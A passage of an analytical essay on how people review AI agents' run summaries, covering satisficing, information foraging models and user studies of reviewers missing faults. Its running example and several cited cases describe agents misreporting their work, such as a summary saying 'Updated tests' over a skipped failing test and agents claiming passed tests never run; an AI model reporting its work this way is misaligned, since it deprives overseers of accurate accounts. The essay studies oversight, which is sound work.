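The browser warnings are the best evidence on the other side. People who saw them had to make a decision and were explicitly told of a danger, yet they almost never asked for details. A warning interrupts someone who is trying to reach a website, though, whereas reviewing is a reviewer's main task. But many people who check an agent's work are also waiting to use it, and for them the summary may be an interruption much like a browser warning.

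Reviewers also find something useful less often than searchers do, since most of the steps they open have nothing wrong with them and so give them little reason to open another. A long run contains far more steps than anyone will want to open.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because a sense of duty probably affects whether a reviewer opens anything at all, while the number of steps limits the share they open. A conscientious reviewer might open two steps in every run, which is an expansion rate of 25 percent for a run with eight steps and 2 percent for a run with 100.

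So a reviewer's expansion rate could easily be well above Wikipedia's and still be too low for them to find most faults. The rate also doesn't show whether they opened the right steps. A reviewer of the payments run who opens "Found the rounding error" and "Edited the payment module" has opened a quarter of the labels, a higher rate than any in the table, but has not seen the skipped test.

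## Stopping because the summary looks good enough

A reviewer who satisfices reads the summary until it meets their rough standard for an acceptable run, then stops. They never estimate the chance that a step contains a fault. Satisficing takes much less effort than the expansion rule, but it sometimes leads to a very different decision.

### Aspiration levels

Herbert Simon described this way of choosing in two papers. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) gives the example of someone selling a house, who settles on an acceptable price and takes the first offer that reaches it. To find the best price, the seller would have to know which offers were still to come and how likely each one was. A satisficing seller only has to compare each offer with the acceptable price, or aspiration level. This level can change with experience, rising when acceptable options are easy to find and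 falling when they are scarce. In a 1956 paper, Simon imagined a simple creature searching for food and showed that it could survive without comparing its options, as long as food was common enough.

Suppose the reviewer of the payments run will accept a repair if the summary names a cause, a change to the code and a round of tests. The second label supplies the cause, the third the change and the fourth the tests. The reviewer can therefore stop at the fourth label without reading the fifth, "Updated tests". Rewriting that label as "Skipped 1 failing test" wouldn't help, because this reviewer never gets to it.

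A reviewer who weighs the effort of opening a step against the expected benefit uses different information from the satisficer. With the invented numbers from the earlier example, this reviewer also leaves every step closed. But if a missed fault took ten hours to repair instead of one, they should open all eight steps. The satisficer would still stop at the fourth label, unless the higher stakes led them to raise their standard, for example by insisting on seeing a test result. None of the eight labels gives one, so they would then have to expand a step.

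### SNIF-ACT

Fu and Pirolli (2007), in *SNIF-ACT*, built satisficing into a simulation of someone looking for information on a website. The simulated user reads the links on a page one at a time. After each link, they can read the next one, click the best link so far or go back to the previous page. The model gives each action a utility and updates it after every link:

Read on: U_new = (U_old + scent of this link) / (1 + n)

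Click: U_new = (U_old + scent of the best link so far) / (1 + k + n)

Go back: U_new = (average scent of earlier pages) − (average scent of the n links read here) − (cost of going back)

Here n is the number of links the user has read on this page, and k is a constant that makes clicking unattractive at first. Scent comes from spreading activation. The user then picks an action partly at random, with probability

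P(a) = e^(U_a/τ) / Σ_b e^(U_b/τ)

where the sum runs over the available actions and τ sets the amount of randomness. An action with a higher utility is more likely, but never certain.

Fu and Pirolli illustrate this with a page whose first five links have scents falling steadily from 10 to 2, and whose remaining links all have a scent of 2. Earlier pages averaged 10, k and the cost of going back are both 5, and τ is 1. Their formulas give these utilities:

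| Links read | Scent of latest link | Read on | Click best link | Go back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5.0 | 1.4 | −5.0 |
| 3 | 6 | 2.6 | 1.3 | −3.0 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

At first, the user will most likely keep reading. By the fifth link, clicking is the most attractive action, and a user who clicks will choose the first link because no later one has looked better. By the ninth, the page is so disappointing compared with earlier pages that going back is slightly more attractive. The model has no fixed aspiration level, so what counts as good enough depends on what the user has already seen on this page and earlier ones.

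We can apply the same formulas to the payments run by inventing scents of 3, 10, 8 and 2 for its first four labels. After the fourth label, reading on has a utility of 0.99 and opening the best step so far has a utility of 1.13, so the simulated reviewer is already slightly more likely to open "Found the rounding error" than to read the fifth label.

Fu and Pirolli tested the model on 590 sessions in which 74 people looked for answers on Yahoo's help pages or on the internal website of Pirolli's research center. The participants could not use the sites' search engines. The researchers compared how often people and the model chose each link. They also tested an older version of the model, which evaluates every link on a page before choosing, and a model in which the chance of clicking depends only on how far down the page the user has read. The table shows R², the share of the variation in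 people's choices that each model accounted for.

| Model | Yahoo help pages | Internal website |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Reads every link | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Position only | 0.45 | 0.03 |

The satisficing model also predicted fairly well when people would go back (R² of 0.80 and 0.73). These figures make the model look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers left out the least visited pages and returned the model to the participants' path whenever it strayed. But the errors made by the version that reads everything also suggest that people satisfice. It missed popular links near the top of the page, and most of the links that only it chose were near the bottom.

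In four of the eight tasks on the internal website, no participant found the answer. The satisficing model, now choosing its own path, never found it either. The version that reads every link found it in 7 to 24 percent of its attempts, so a user who kept reading could sometimes have found it too.

SNIF-ACT describes a reviewer's reading better than it describes how a review ends. Its user leaves a page when the links are disappointing. The model has no action for accepting the work, so it doesn't cover a reviewer who stops because the summary looks fine.

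### Noise, memory and the cost of each step

Jin and colleagues criticize SNIF-ACT for considering only the next move. In their own model, a simulated user navigates a menu with several levels and can inspect an option, select it or return to the level above. The user gains 20 points for reaching the target and loses 0.01 for each step before that. It learns through repeated attempts which moves earn the most points, so the model needs no hand-written rule for when to stop reading.

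This user perceives scent with random error and can keep only the four strongest options in mind across the whole menu. It also forgets. With the values that Jin and colleagues chose by fitting the model to human results, the strength of its memory of an option is

M = 2^(−d/5) × (0.5 + 1.5ψ + 0.8√V + 0.5√C)

where d is the number of steps since it last looked at the option, ψ is the option's scent, and V and C count how often it has viewed and selected the option. Once M falls below 1, the user forgets what it learned.

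The word-count scents worked out earlier were 0.52 for "Found the rounding error" and 0 for "Updated tests". At these values, a simulated user who looks at each label once remembers the first for five steps and the second for one. A human reviewer can reread a label, but one with so little scent gives them hardly any reason to.

The trained user typically selects an option before inspecting everything on the page. Jin and colleagues argue this is the best policy for someone with these limits, and that only a user with perfect memory and no penalty for looking further would inspect everything. But the policy depends on looking ahead. When they made the user care much less about future rewards, it chose hastily and often wrongly.

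The model reproduces the direction of three effects found in people. It takes more steps when labels are ambiguous or have little scent. It also takes more steps when the menu is deeper, averaging 25.6 for 64 options on three levels and 13.5 for 64 options on two. It finds targets slightly faster when they are at the top or left of the page.

The model shows that early stopping can be a sensible response to noise, forgetting and effort, but not that this is why people stop. The researchers tuned it to match the first two effects and trained it on layouts with more targets at the top and left, which favored looking there first. They also rebuilt the test menus from incomplete descriptions of older experiments. They did not try to match people's times or individual paths, and say that no public data set would have let them compare paths.

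A navigator who chooses too early also soon finds out, because the page doesn't contain the target, and loses only a few steps by going back. A reviewer who accepts the payments run at the fourth label gets no such signal. The skipped test remains in the program, and when a customer eventually receives a wrong bill, people may never trace the error back to this review.

### Leaving a page of search results

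Wu, Kelly and Sud (2014) tested how the look of a whole page of search results affects when people stop, in *Using Information Scent and Need for Cognition to Understand Online Search Behavior*. They gave university staff six open-ended research tasks, such as learning about methods of tattoo removal, and analyzed the searches of 47 people. The first three searches in each task returned results the researchers had prepared, whatever the participants typed. In half the tasks, the first page of ten results began with one, three or five relevant results, and the rest were irrelevant.

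| Relevant results on the first page | Left without clicking any result | Tried a new search | Ended the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.9% | 78% | 1% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 72% | 10% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 50% | 28% |

The last two columns show what people did after seeing the first page. In the remaining cases, they went on to the second page of results.

People who saw a page with one relevant result often gave up on it without opening anything, and nearly always kept working on the task. People who saw five relevant results opened more results, but were also much more likely to decide that they had finished. This was reasonable, since they had found more useful material. But feeling finished is risky for a reviewer if the feeling comes only from how the summary looks, and eight plausible labels may produce it before the reviewer has opened a step.

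In the other tasks, every first page had four relevant results, but their positions varied. Participants left without clicking 20.2 percent of the time when those results were at ranks four to seven, and 10.2 percent of the time when they were at ranks one, two, five and eight. Wu and colleagues suggest that some people never got far enough down the page to see that it was good. Simulated searchers also behave more like real ones if they can judge a page as a whole and leave before examining any result in detail.

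The participants also completed a questionnaire on how much they enjoyed mental effort. Those who enjoyed it more went to further pages of results less often, so early stopping does not simply reflect a dislike of thinking. Some people preferred to put their effort into writing a better query. By analogy, a conscientious reviewer might ask the agent a follow-up question instead of expanding a step, and would get another summary in reply.

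A stopping model based on the rate of gain can also predict searchers' behavior. Azzopardi, Thomas and Craswell (2018), in *Measuring the Utility of Search Engine Result Pages*, analyzed 1,000 popular queries and found that a measure based on foraging theory was better than common measures at predicting how far down the results people went and how long they spent. These searchers may still have been satisficing, because a person whose standard depends on what they have seen so far may stop at about the same point as one who tracks their rate of gain, and a search log can't show the difference.

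### Stopping rules and tidy summaries

Maxwell, Azzopardi and colleagues note in *Searching and stopping* that searchers have trouble stating their criteria for stopping and typically rely on an intuition that what they have is "good enough". Wu and colleagues got more specific answers by showing participants recordings of their own searches. Some had stopped once they met the requirements of the task, found both positive and negative views, or found several credible sources. Others had wanted a set number of relevant pages, usually between three and six. Only a few mentioned intuition. However, people can be good at explaining their behavior after the fact, so these answers may make their decisions seem more orderly than they were.

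Glenn Browne, Mitzi Pitts and James Wetherbe set out five such rules in *Cognitive Stopping Rules for Terminating Information Search in Online Tasks* (2007). In their experiment, 115 people each did three web searches, and the rule they used depended on the kind of task. The table applies each rule to the payments summary.

| Rule | The searcher stops when | In the payments summary |
|---|---|---|
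| Mental list | They have found every item on a list | A list of cause, change and tests is complete at the fourth label |
| Representational stability | Their picture of the situation stops changing | The picture of a competent repair is complete by the fourth label, and the rest fit it |
| Difference threshold | New information adds too little | "Cleaned up" adds almost nothing |
| Magnitude threshold | They have gathered enough in total | Eight labels may feel like enough |
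| Single criterion | They know enough about one chosen point | It depends on the point |

A tidy summary easily satisfies the first four rules. The representational stability rule is especially risky, because a reviewer can form the same stable picture from a summary that omits the surprises as from a run that had none. How well the single-criterion rule works depends on the criterion. A reviewer who asks "Did the agent run the tests?" can stop at the fourth label, but one who asks "Did every test run and pass?" has to look below the top level for the answer. A mental list works equally well if it includes that second question.

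### Too little suspicion of silence

No label in the payments run refers to a test result. A suspicious reviewer might reason that an agent whose tests had all passed would have said so. People often fail to reason this way, even in much simpler situations.

The economists Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). In their game, a sender sees a secret number from 1 to 5 and can reveal it truthfully or stay silent. A receiver then guesses the number and earns more for an accurate guess, while the sender earns more when the guess is high.

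In theory, a receiver should guess 1 whenever the sender is silent. A sender with a 5 gains by revealing it, so silence implies a 4 or less. A sender with a 4 should then reveal it to avoid being taken for someone with a lower number, and the same argument applies to 3 and 2. In the experiment, senders revealed high numbers and often kept quiet about low ones. But many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, at least when they did not get repeated feedback on their guesses.

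A reviewer has a harder task than these receivers, who knew that the sender had a number and could reveal it. A missing result should worry a reviewer more the more often the agent normally includes one. Suppose an agent gives the result in 90 percent of its labels for sound test steps and 20 percent of those for faulty ones. The result is then missing from 80 percent of labels for faulty steps and 10 percent of those for sound ones, so a missing result has a diagnosticity of 8. At the fault rate of 1 percent used earlier, a missing result raises the chance of a fault to about 7.5 percent. The expected gain from expanding the step rises to 188 seconds, far more than the 30 seconds it takes.

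If a template writes the labels and never includes results, the absence of results is uninformative. A reviewer who has seen only one summary can't tell whether the template never includes results or this particular summary left them out. So reviewers sometimes miss an omission because they don't know what the display would normally show, which the economists' participants did know. An omission can be informative even if the agent didn't intend to hide anything.

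### Satisfaction of search

Finding one fault can also make people less likely to find the next. Radiologists call this satisfaction of search. In a 1990 experiment, Kevin Berbaum and colleagues added simulated lung nodules to chest X-rays that already showed other abnormalities. Radiologists detected the original abnormalities less accurately when the nodules were present.

Radiologists who find one abnormality sometimes miss another, an error called "satisfaction of search" because they were thought to feel satisfied and stop. Later studies found that they usually kept looking after the first discovery and sometimes looked straight at the abnormality they missed, so early stopping is only part of the explanation. The first discovery may also use up attention or affect what they expect to find next.

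A reviewer of the payments run might expand "Cleaned up", find that the agent left a temporary file behind, and send the work back. Stopping at the first fault is fine if it's enough to reject the run for good, but a reviewer who sends work back usually expects the agent to correct it. The agent then deletes the file but still doesn't run the skipped test, and the new summary looks even better because the reviewer knows it reflects their own correction.

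The label "Found the rounding error" could conceivably have a similar effect, since it shows the reviewer an error that someone has already found. But the radiology experiments don't test this, and a reviewer knows that this error was the reason for the run. Radiologists also see the whole image, so missing a fault under an unopened label is a different kind of failure. The evidence applies best to a reviewer who has opened a long step and must find several faults in it.

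### When satisficing is a sound policy

There is a good argument for satisficing, because a reviewer who accepts a good-looking summary may be making reasonable use of limited time. Applying the expansion rule requires a fault rate and a detection rate that hardly any reviewer knows, and working them out takes time. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a reviewer who opened nothing spent less time overall than one who opened everything, even counting the time spent repairing the faults that got through. Jin and colleagues make much the same case for navigators, arguing that someone who has limited memory and spends effort on every step shouldn't inspect everything.

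For this to work, the look of the summary has to vary with the quality of the work. In the earlier example, 7.7 percent of eight-step runs contained a fault. Suppose that 95 percent of sound runs have a tidy summary but only 30 percent of faulty runs do, because an agent in trouble leaves failed attempts and half-finished steps in view. Among the runs with tidy summaries, the share with a fault is then

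(0.077 × 0.30) / (0.077 × 0.30 + 0.923 × 0.95) = 0.026

or 2.6 percent. A reviewer who accepts tidy runs and examines the others lets through only a third as many faults per accepted run as one who accepts everything. But if 95 percent of faulty runs look tidy too, the share stays at 7.7 percent, and the reviewer's standard does no work at all.

Web pages usually meet this condition. Search engines are designed to put useful pages first, and a searcher who clicks a bad link can see that it was bad. There is less reason to expect agents' summaries to meet it, because the same language model can describe bad work as fluently as good work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's comparison of final reports gives this worry some support, since the reports left out almost the same share of actions whether or not developers later changed the code. That share is only one feature of a report, though, and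 a reviewer may notice others that do vary with quality.

A stricter standard does not help if it covers only how the summary reads. A reviewer could insist on a named cause, two rounds of tests and a tidy ending, and the payments run would still pass. "All tests pass" would satisfy a stricter reviewer, but agents have written that without running any tests. A higher standard filters out faulty runs only if it requires something faulty runs are less likely to have, such as a count of skipped tests that the software takes directly from the test output.

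## What reviewers of agent runs do

Studies of people reviewing agents' work broadly support the view that reviewers satisfice. They tend to start from the result or a summary, look deeper if something seems wrong, and accept the work if nothing does. However, most of these studies are small, and they provide more evidence about the faults reviewers miss than about the labels they open.

In an early study of this kind, *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents* (2017), Penney, Dodge and colleagues applied foraging theory to the strategy game StarCraft II. They showed 20 students, working in pairs, a 16-minute recording of a match and asked them to note the decisions that most affected the outcome. They told the students that one player was an AI, although both were human professionals. The students could rewind, move around the map and open panels with more detail, but they still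 missed events that were important to them, and reluctantly ignored others because following everything took too much effort.

Of the 202 questions the students asked aloud, 148 were about what had happened in the game and only 21 about why a player had or hadn't done something. A list of labels suits people who mostly want to know what happened, as long as the labels include the part that matters. A later article by Penney, Dodge and colleagues added a study of people assessing a real AI.

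### Looking deeper at signs of trouble

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 people, on how well people check agent runs in Magentic-UI. In the first, employees of a large technology company gave the agent three tasks at once: adding a pizza to a shopping cart, listing the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and calculating how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. They could edit the agent's plan, take over its browser and try again. The result was wrong in one of nine finished attempts at the pizza task, five of ten at the recipe task and ten of twelve at the aquarium task.

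These figures combine the agent's mistakes with the reviewer's, so they don't measure how often reviewers missed an error. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three arrived at the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant read in the log that the agent had added three items and believed it, but the cart contained only two.

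Many participants checked the final result without reading the log, or looked further only if something in the result seemed unlikely. One described starting with the high-level summary, clicking into it when they saw "signs of inaccuracy", and then comparing the text with the screenshots. This is an efficient way to review if faults are visible at the top level, but some are not, such as an estimated price that looks like any other price.

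Other participants saw a sign of a possible problem and did nothing about it. One noticed that the agent was not using the official website, remarked that this defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway. Another saw that the agent had found only five of the six recipes and thought this was "probably good enough". The missing recipe was arguably not a fault for the second participant, who knew about it and accepted it. The unofficial website is more worrying, because the first participant had a reason to check the price and didn't.

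Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, saw a similar pattern when they watched four engineers at a software company in the Philippines use Cline, a programming agent, to write a script that copied data between Excel files. All four concentrated on the initial request, and three read the agent's plan carefully. Their attention dropped once Cline began to work and text filled the screen. Two looked away from the laptop until Cline had results or a question for them. A third made the remark that became the paper's title, but he looked more closely when he noticed inconsistencies in the output, and gave Cline clearer instructions until the result was right.

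Once the Excel file looked correct, the engineers left the code as it was. Afterwards, none of them could say how many functions the script contained, and only two could explain what the first one did. Someone can check a program well without counting its functions, and four people are too few to show how common the pattern is. But Catalan and colleagues describe a strategy that also fits many of the Magentic-UI participants. People start with the easiest check that could confirm the task is complete, and examine the process only if that check fails.

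### The "reasonable process"

Participants in the first Magentic-UI study found the full display long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues prepared three shorter summaries by hand for the second. The Flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The Citation version explained the answer in a short text with underlined phrases that people could click for evidence. The Specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a check mark beside each one the agent had met. It also listed the agent's assumptions, such as that a family buying a museum membership would bring no guests. All three led to annotated screenshots, and the full log was available beside them.

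Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged whether finished answers were correct. The counts in the table are derived from the published percentages.

| Summary | Correct judgments on wrong answers | Correct judgments on right answers | Average time | Times people consulted the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 391 s | 4 |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 390 s | 2 |
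| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 525 s | 8 |

The Specification did best on wrong answers and the Flowchart did worst, but they differed by only six judgments. Each design also had its own tasks, so differences in question difficulty may explain some of the gap. For some tasks, the researchers counted "insufficient information" as a correct response.

Six participants said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process. Another concluded that the answer must be correct because the agent's steps followed logically from its plan.

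To see why this reasoning fails, suppose an agent has to find the price of a child's ticket. It opens the museum's website, finds the page of prices, reads one and reports it. These steps look the same whether the agent reads the child's price or the adult's, so a reasonable list of steps has a diagnosticity close to 1 for mistakes in carrying out a step. The list is better evidence about missing steps. One participant correctly rejected an answer because the agent had never checked whether the person who wrote a review had a child, as the task required. The payments run has no missing step, so its list would not reveal the fault.

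Evidence could also reassure people too much. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display "shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". When several screenshots supported a single point, five participants didn't look at every one, so a click on a label doesn't guarantee that the reviewer has seen everything beneath it.

The last column of the table is the closest measure of expansion rate in these studies. Each design produced about 35 judgments, so participants turned to the log in at most 23 percent of tasks with the Specification and 6 percent with the Citation version. Half of the participants never used the log's text. People consulted it most with the Specification because that summary left them unsure what the agent had done. A high expansion rate can therefore reflect a confusing summary rather than a suspicious reviewer.

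Participants also ranked the designs alongside the original Magentic-UI display. On average, they liked the original least, although they thought its detail would make it the most helpful for checking an answer. They seem to have preferred not to read that detail.

### More confidence without more accuracy

The third study tested an interface that combined the Specification with the full log. The interface marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and clicking a requirement or assumption took people to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with a copy of the original display. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes for each.

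Accuracy was 77 percent with the new interface and 73 percent with the old one, or 37 and 35 correct judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The two extra correct judgments came from accepting two more sound answers with the new interface. The results give no sign that the new interface helped people find faults, though a study this small could easily miss a real improvement.

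The new interface seemed to save time. Participants who caught a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with it and 271 with the old display, though the confidence interval for this difference includes zero. Participants who missed a wrong answer were more confident in their mistake with the new interface, with an average rating of 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. The interval for this difference only just excludes zero, so the rise in confidence is also uncertain.

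Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green check marks may have made people overconfident. The researchers had assigned the marks based on the agent's log, so the interface showed a check mark even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement. The marks looked like independent checks but only repeated the agent's claims. Participants also tended to verify the parts of a task they could easily judge, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

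All twelve participants used the text of the log at some point, compared with half in the second study. This may be because the log was now linked directly to the summary, but the participants and tasks were different too. Participants could also visit the websites and redo the tasks, and many did, which may have reduced any difference between the two interfaces. Several said they would not go to so much trouble in everyday life, so people may catch fewer wrong answers in ordinary use than the 13 of 24 caught here.

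### Faults that pass the automatic checks

People also miss faults that no label hides. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks each. An agent wrote code in an editor, where participants could read it, change it and run it on their own inputs. The code had to pass automatic checks before participants could hand in a task. The researchers told participants that these checks covered only basic behavior. Two of the agent's six solutions were correct, two had a fault that made the checks fail, and two had a defect that the checks did not catch.

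Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39 percent). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix the defect (79 percent), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. The longer time presumably includes fixing the defect after finding it, so the difference does not prove that a slower review finds more.

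One task closely resembles the payments example. The agent had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could rerun the supplied example, or ask the agent to check its work, and see nothing wrong. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the balance should have been zero.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got with each silent defect:

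| What the participant did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the required ones | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more defects without going through all these stages. In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never had evidence that could reveal the defect. In the other nine, they had that evidence but failed to recognize or fix the defect. So the main difficulty was knowing what to look at, as it is for a reviewer choosing among labels.

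Participants who had revealing evidence recognized the defect 30 times out of 35 (86 percent), which is higher than the invented 70 percent chance of noticing a fault in the earlier calculations. But these participants had usually worked out for themselves what might go wrong, so they were well prepared to interpret the result. Someone who opens "Updated tests" out of curiosity may be less likely to see why a skipped test matters.

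After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28 percent to 51 percent, although they were no more likely to make an extra check. More of their checks addressed the specific task, and they recognized more of the defects, though practice may explain some of the gain. On tasks where they fixed the defect, participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Counting clicks would miss both differences, so an expansion rate can only roughly measure how well someone reviews.

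Programming skill made a large difference. Beginners fixed 17 percent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. Experience with AI agents had no measurable effect.

A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. When a silent defect came immediately after a task whose checks had failed, participants fixed 12 of 24 (50 percent). When one sound task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11 (9 percent). The second group had only six people, and the defects varied widely in difficulty, with success rates from 8 to 75 percent. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but they regard it as suggestive. Overall, participants fixed about 40 percent of silent defects, whether these came before or after a visible failure.

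The code was always in view, so the study can't show how a collapsed summary affects reviewers, but it suggests that they would miss many faults even if they opened every step. The 39 percent figure is specific to these defects, which the researchers designed to pass the checks, and to tasks involving a single function. A fault in a long run might be harder to find, or easier if it affects something the reviewer knows well.

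### Shortcuts that developers describe

Developers report similar habits. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. All but one used agents several times a week, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and those who did mostly skimmed. They gave more attention to finished work and used four shortcuts to review it: judging the work by the agent's plan, taking passed tests as proof that the code was correct, scanning the output for anything odd, and trusting the agent on subjects they didn't know.

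Each shortcut replaces a difficult check with an easier one, and each can fail. A developer who looks only at the plan may approve steps that the agent later abandoned, and one who trusts passed tests would accept the payments run. One developer scanned the agent's reasoning and closing summary to confirm that its work matched what it said. This can catch contradictions, but not a mistake that the agent repeats in its reasoning, code and summary.

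Dhanorkar and colleagues call this behavior satisficing, Simon's term, and regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to work that is too fast and complex to follow completely. Developers also adjusted their effort to the stakes, in line with the expansion rule. One read and approved every line because colleagues' decisions would depend on knowing exactly how the code worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Most gave their agents fairly small tasks, so these shortcuts may work less well on runs that last for hours.

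In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered questions about the permission requests an agent makes before acting. Of those 107, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skim them, and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. About a third check which file a request names, and a quarter focus on the command or title.

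Respondents also said they look more closely at some requests than others: 76.6 percent take more care when a request would let an agent write or delete something or gain extra privileges, and 63.6 percent do so when a request is unexpected. A label that mentions a deletion may therefore attract attention even if it has little to do with the task. "Updated tests" describes a change to files, but a programmer would expect an agent to update tests during a repair, so the label may not arouse much suspicion.

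An agent waits for an answer to a permission request, but nothing prompts a reviewer to open a finished step. Of the survey's 115 respondents, 73.9 percent said they manually review an agent's changes, and 67.0 percent said they check its reasoning, logs or sequence of actions. These figures don't measure how often reviewers open a step, because someone who looks at a log once a month can truthfully say they check logs.

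Reviewers may also overstate how carefully they review. Salerno and colleagues mention eye-tracking research that found a gap between how code reviewers said they would review and what they did. But one practitioner they interviewed admitted that, with three hours left before a deadline, they would read nothing, test the result and ship it if it worked. Another said they step in when an agent claims to have done something but doesn't show the changes. Like a suspicious reader of the payments summary, this practitioner treats missing evidence as a warning.

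### Reading the agent's thinking

Some agents also show their "thinking", text the model writes about the task before it acts. In the same survey, 42.1 percent of respondents said they sometimes skip this text or read less of it because of lack of time, fatigue or too much information.

Anthropic hid the thinking in Claude Code's interface in 2026. Boris Cherny, posting as bcherny, wrote that the company did so "since most people don't look at it". He gave no figures and did not say how Anthropic knew this or what counted as looking. He also said that hiding the thinking made Claude Code respond faster, because it no longer needed to produce summaries of the thinking. Users could turn the display back on in their settings.

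The claim is plausible but hard to verify, because a click log can show that someone opened hidden text but not whether they read text that was already on the screen. Several users replied that they did read the thinking. One used it to stop the agent when it was going the wrong way, and to work out afterwards what had gone wrong. Another often discovered from it that they had left something out of their instructions. Both sides could be right, since a feature that most people ignore may still be important to a minority.

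The claim is also weak evidence of how reviewers treat collapsed steps, since a reviewer could sensibly ignore the thinking and still open "Updated tests" to see which lines changed.

### Missing measurements

None of the studies described here recorded how often reviewers expanded the steps of a collapsed summary, and none changed only the wording of the labels. The three summaries for Magentic-UI differed in format, content and task, and the final interface introduced several new features at once. The studies' results therefore can't show whether a better label would have led more people to the fault.

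There is little direct evidence that people who open more of an agent's work find more faults. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that people who reviewed an agent's changes file by file understood the resulting code better than people who accepted the edits automatically, but still less well than the average for people who had worked with a chatbot. Participants chose how to review, so the more careful reviewers might have understood the code better anyway. Someone can also understand a program well and still miss a skipped test.

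An experiment on labels could show the same payments run to two groups of reviewers, with the fifth step labelled "Updated tests" for one group and "Skipped 1 failing test" for the other. It would need to record which steps reviewers opened and whether they rejected the run, because a clear label might let them spot the fault without opening anything. If the clearer label raised the share of reviewers who opened that step from 10 to 20 percent, the experiment would need about 200 reviewers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the 5 percent significance level. By comparison, the three Magentic-UI studies had 28 participants in total.

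## How repeated review changes the habit of expanding

Someone who reviews the same agent's runs week after week forms an opinion of what each label usually covers, based mostly on the steps they have opened. Because faults are rare, nearly all of those steps were sound, and each sound step gives the reviewer a little less reason to open the next.

### What a reviewer learns from opening steps

Suppose that 1 percent of an agent's steps contain a fault. A reviewer who opens 50 steps has a 61 percent chance (0.99⁵⁰) of opening none that are faulty. If the reviewer notices only 70 percent of the faults in the steps they open, as in the earlier invented example, the chance of finding nothing rises to 70 percent (0.993⁵⁰). Most reviewers would therefore open 50 steps without seeing any sign that the agent makes mistakes.

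How much this should change their behavior depends on what they believed beforehand. Suppose a reviewer starts out expecting faults in 2 percent of steps, and gives this belief the same weight as having seen 2 faulty steps in 100. After opening n more steps that all look sound, their estimate is

p = 2 / (100 + n)

With the invented figures used earlier, opening a step is worthwhile under the expansion rule only while p is above about 1.2 percent. The estimate of p falls to that level after 68 steps, and the reviewer then stops opening them.

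Stopping is sensible if the agent is that reliable. But if 2 percent of its steps contain a fault, a reviewer still has a 38 percent chance of finding nothing in the first 68 steps and stopping there, even though each further expansion would take 30 seconds and save an expected 50 seconds.

A reviewer who underrates the agent keeps opening steps and finds out that it is better than expected, but one who overrates it stops opening them and gets no more evidence that could correct the mistake. Jerker Denrell and James March called this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. In their account, people who avoid an option after a few bad experiences keep an unfairly low opinion of it, because only trying it again could change their minds. Opening a sound step wastes only half a minute, but that may be enough to make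 a reviewer underrate the value of opening steps.

Steps the reviewer never opens can also mislead them. If someone accepts a run and nothing bad follows, they may count all eight of its steps as sound. Fifty such runs would add 400 steps and lower the reviewer's estimate of the share of faulty steps from 2 percent to 0.4 percent, even though the reviewer opened none of them. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) describe a similar loop in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. People who get good advice from an automated aid come to trust it and check it less, and if this has no bad consequences, they check it even less.

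The same thing can happen with a single kind of label. In the earlier example, a label with a diagnosticity of 5 had a fault beneath it 4.8 percent of the time, so steps with that label were well worth opening. But a reviewer who opens 20 of them has about an even chance of finding no fault, and may conclude that the label is useless.

### Rare events in decisions from experience

People who learn about a risk from experience often act as if it were smaller than it is. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students at the Technion in Haifa choices between pairs of gambles. Half read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half could press each of two buttons as often as they liked to see what it paid before making one choice for real money.

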